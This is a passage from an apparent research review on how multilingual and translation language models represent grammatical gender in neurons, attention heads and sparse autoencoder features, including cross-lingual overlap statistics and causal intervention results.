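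Transformer translation models show a similar asymmetry when the English context reveals gender. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) describes removing a small set of attention heads that respond to such cues, in models that translate from English into Italian, Spanish and French. The models often switched from the correct feminine form to the masculine one, but very rarely the other way. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so the cues presumably concern people. A transformer can also access the noun directly through attention, which an LSTM can't do, so it may have less need for a unit that stores gender from word to word.

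The French units may also respond to a person's gender. One could test this with nouns such as *victime*, which is feminine even when the victim is a man. A unit that follows the grammar should take its feminine value after "la victime" even if an earlier sentence introduces the victim as Paul, while the value of a unit that follows the person should change. Until someone runs a test like this, the French results are strong evidence that single units can carry grammatical gender but very little evidence about bias towards women and men.

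### The same neurons in different languages

All the languages in a multilingual model share the same neurons, so researchers can check directly whether the ones that encode gender in Spanish also do so in Russian. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, did this with 43 languages in multilingual BERT and two sizes of XLM-R. For each language and grammatical category, they trained a probe on the model's last layer and picked the 50 most informative coordinates. They then counted how many of the 50 each pair of languages had in common.

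About 20% overlapped on average across all categories, or roughly 10 of the 50. Two random sets of 50 from a layer of 768 would share about 3. The table gives the share of language pairs whose overlap was statistically significant:

| Category | Pairs compared | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
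| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |

Languages show much less sharing for gender than for number, though usually more than for tense and case. The figures probably understate the sharing, because Stańczak and colleagues corrected strictly for the number of comparisons. If the correction covers the 378 language pairs compared for gender, two languages would need to share about 11 or 12 coordinates for the overlap to count as significant. An overlap of 8 would not be significant, even though it is more than twice the chance level.

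The neurons overlap more between closely related languages. This may be because these languages mark gender in similar ways, or because they share many words. Stańczak and colleagues kept the training and test vocabularies separate within each language, but the Spanish and Italian data could still contain similar words.

Words for people could produce some of the overlap too. The word for "table" is feminine in French (*la table*) and masculine in German (*der Tisch*), but the usual word for "mother" is feminine in both. If the model has coordinates that track whether a word refers to a woman, they would help a probe predict grammatical gender in every language that has a feminine gender. The shared coordinates might then reflect the gender of people more than grammar. Repeating the analysis with only words for objects would show how much of the overlap remains.

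These are residual-stream coordinates, not feed-forward neurons, and Stańczak and colleagues didn't test whether the models use them. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) provides causal evidence for agreement more generally. It used the same kind of mediation analysis as Vig and colleagues and found that languages share the neurons that matter for agreement in models that predict text from left to right.

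*Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) scored how well each feed-forward neuron in BLOOM-560M predicts a concept in each language, and compared the scores across stages of training. Its subtitle describes a shift from language-specific to shared neurons. Some of the similarity between languages depends on a shared script, so it may partly reflect spelling.

The clearest result for gender in larger models comes from sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in activation space rather than single neurons. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and of Aya 23 8B, a model built for 23 languages. They looked for the 32 features that most influence a probe for each grammatical concept in each language. One feature was among the most influential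 for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

Brinkmann and colleagues chose features over neurons because changing a neuron often affects unrelated concepts as well. When they changed a single gender feature during translation, the model often switched gender, for example to a masculine pronoun instead of a feminine one, and this rarely affected tense or number. So a feature chosen for its link to grammatical gender can sometimes change how the model refers to a person. But they picked the feature by hand and had to tune its value for each concept and language. The changes usually required activations well beyond the normal range and sometimes produced nonsense.
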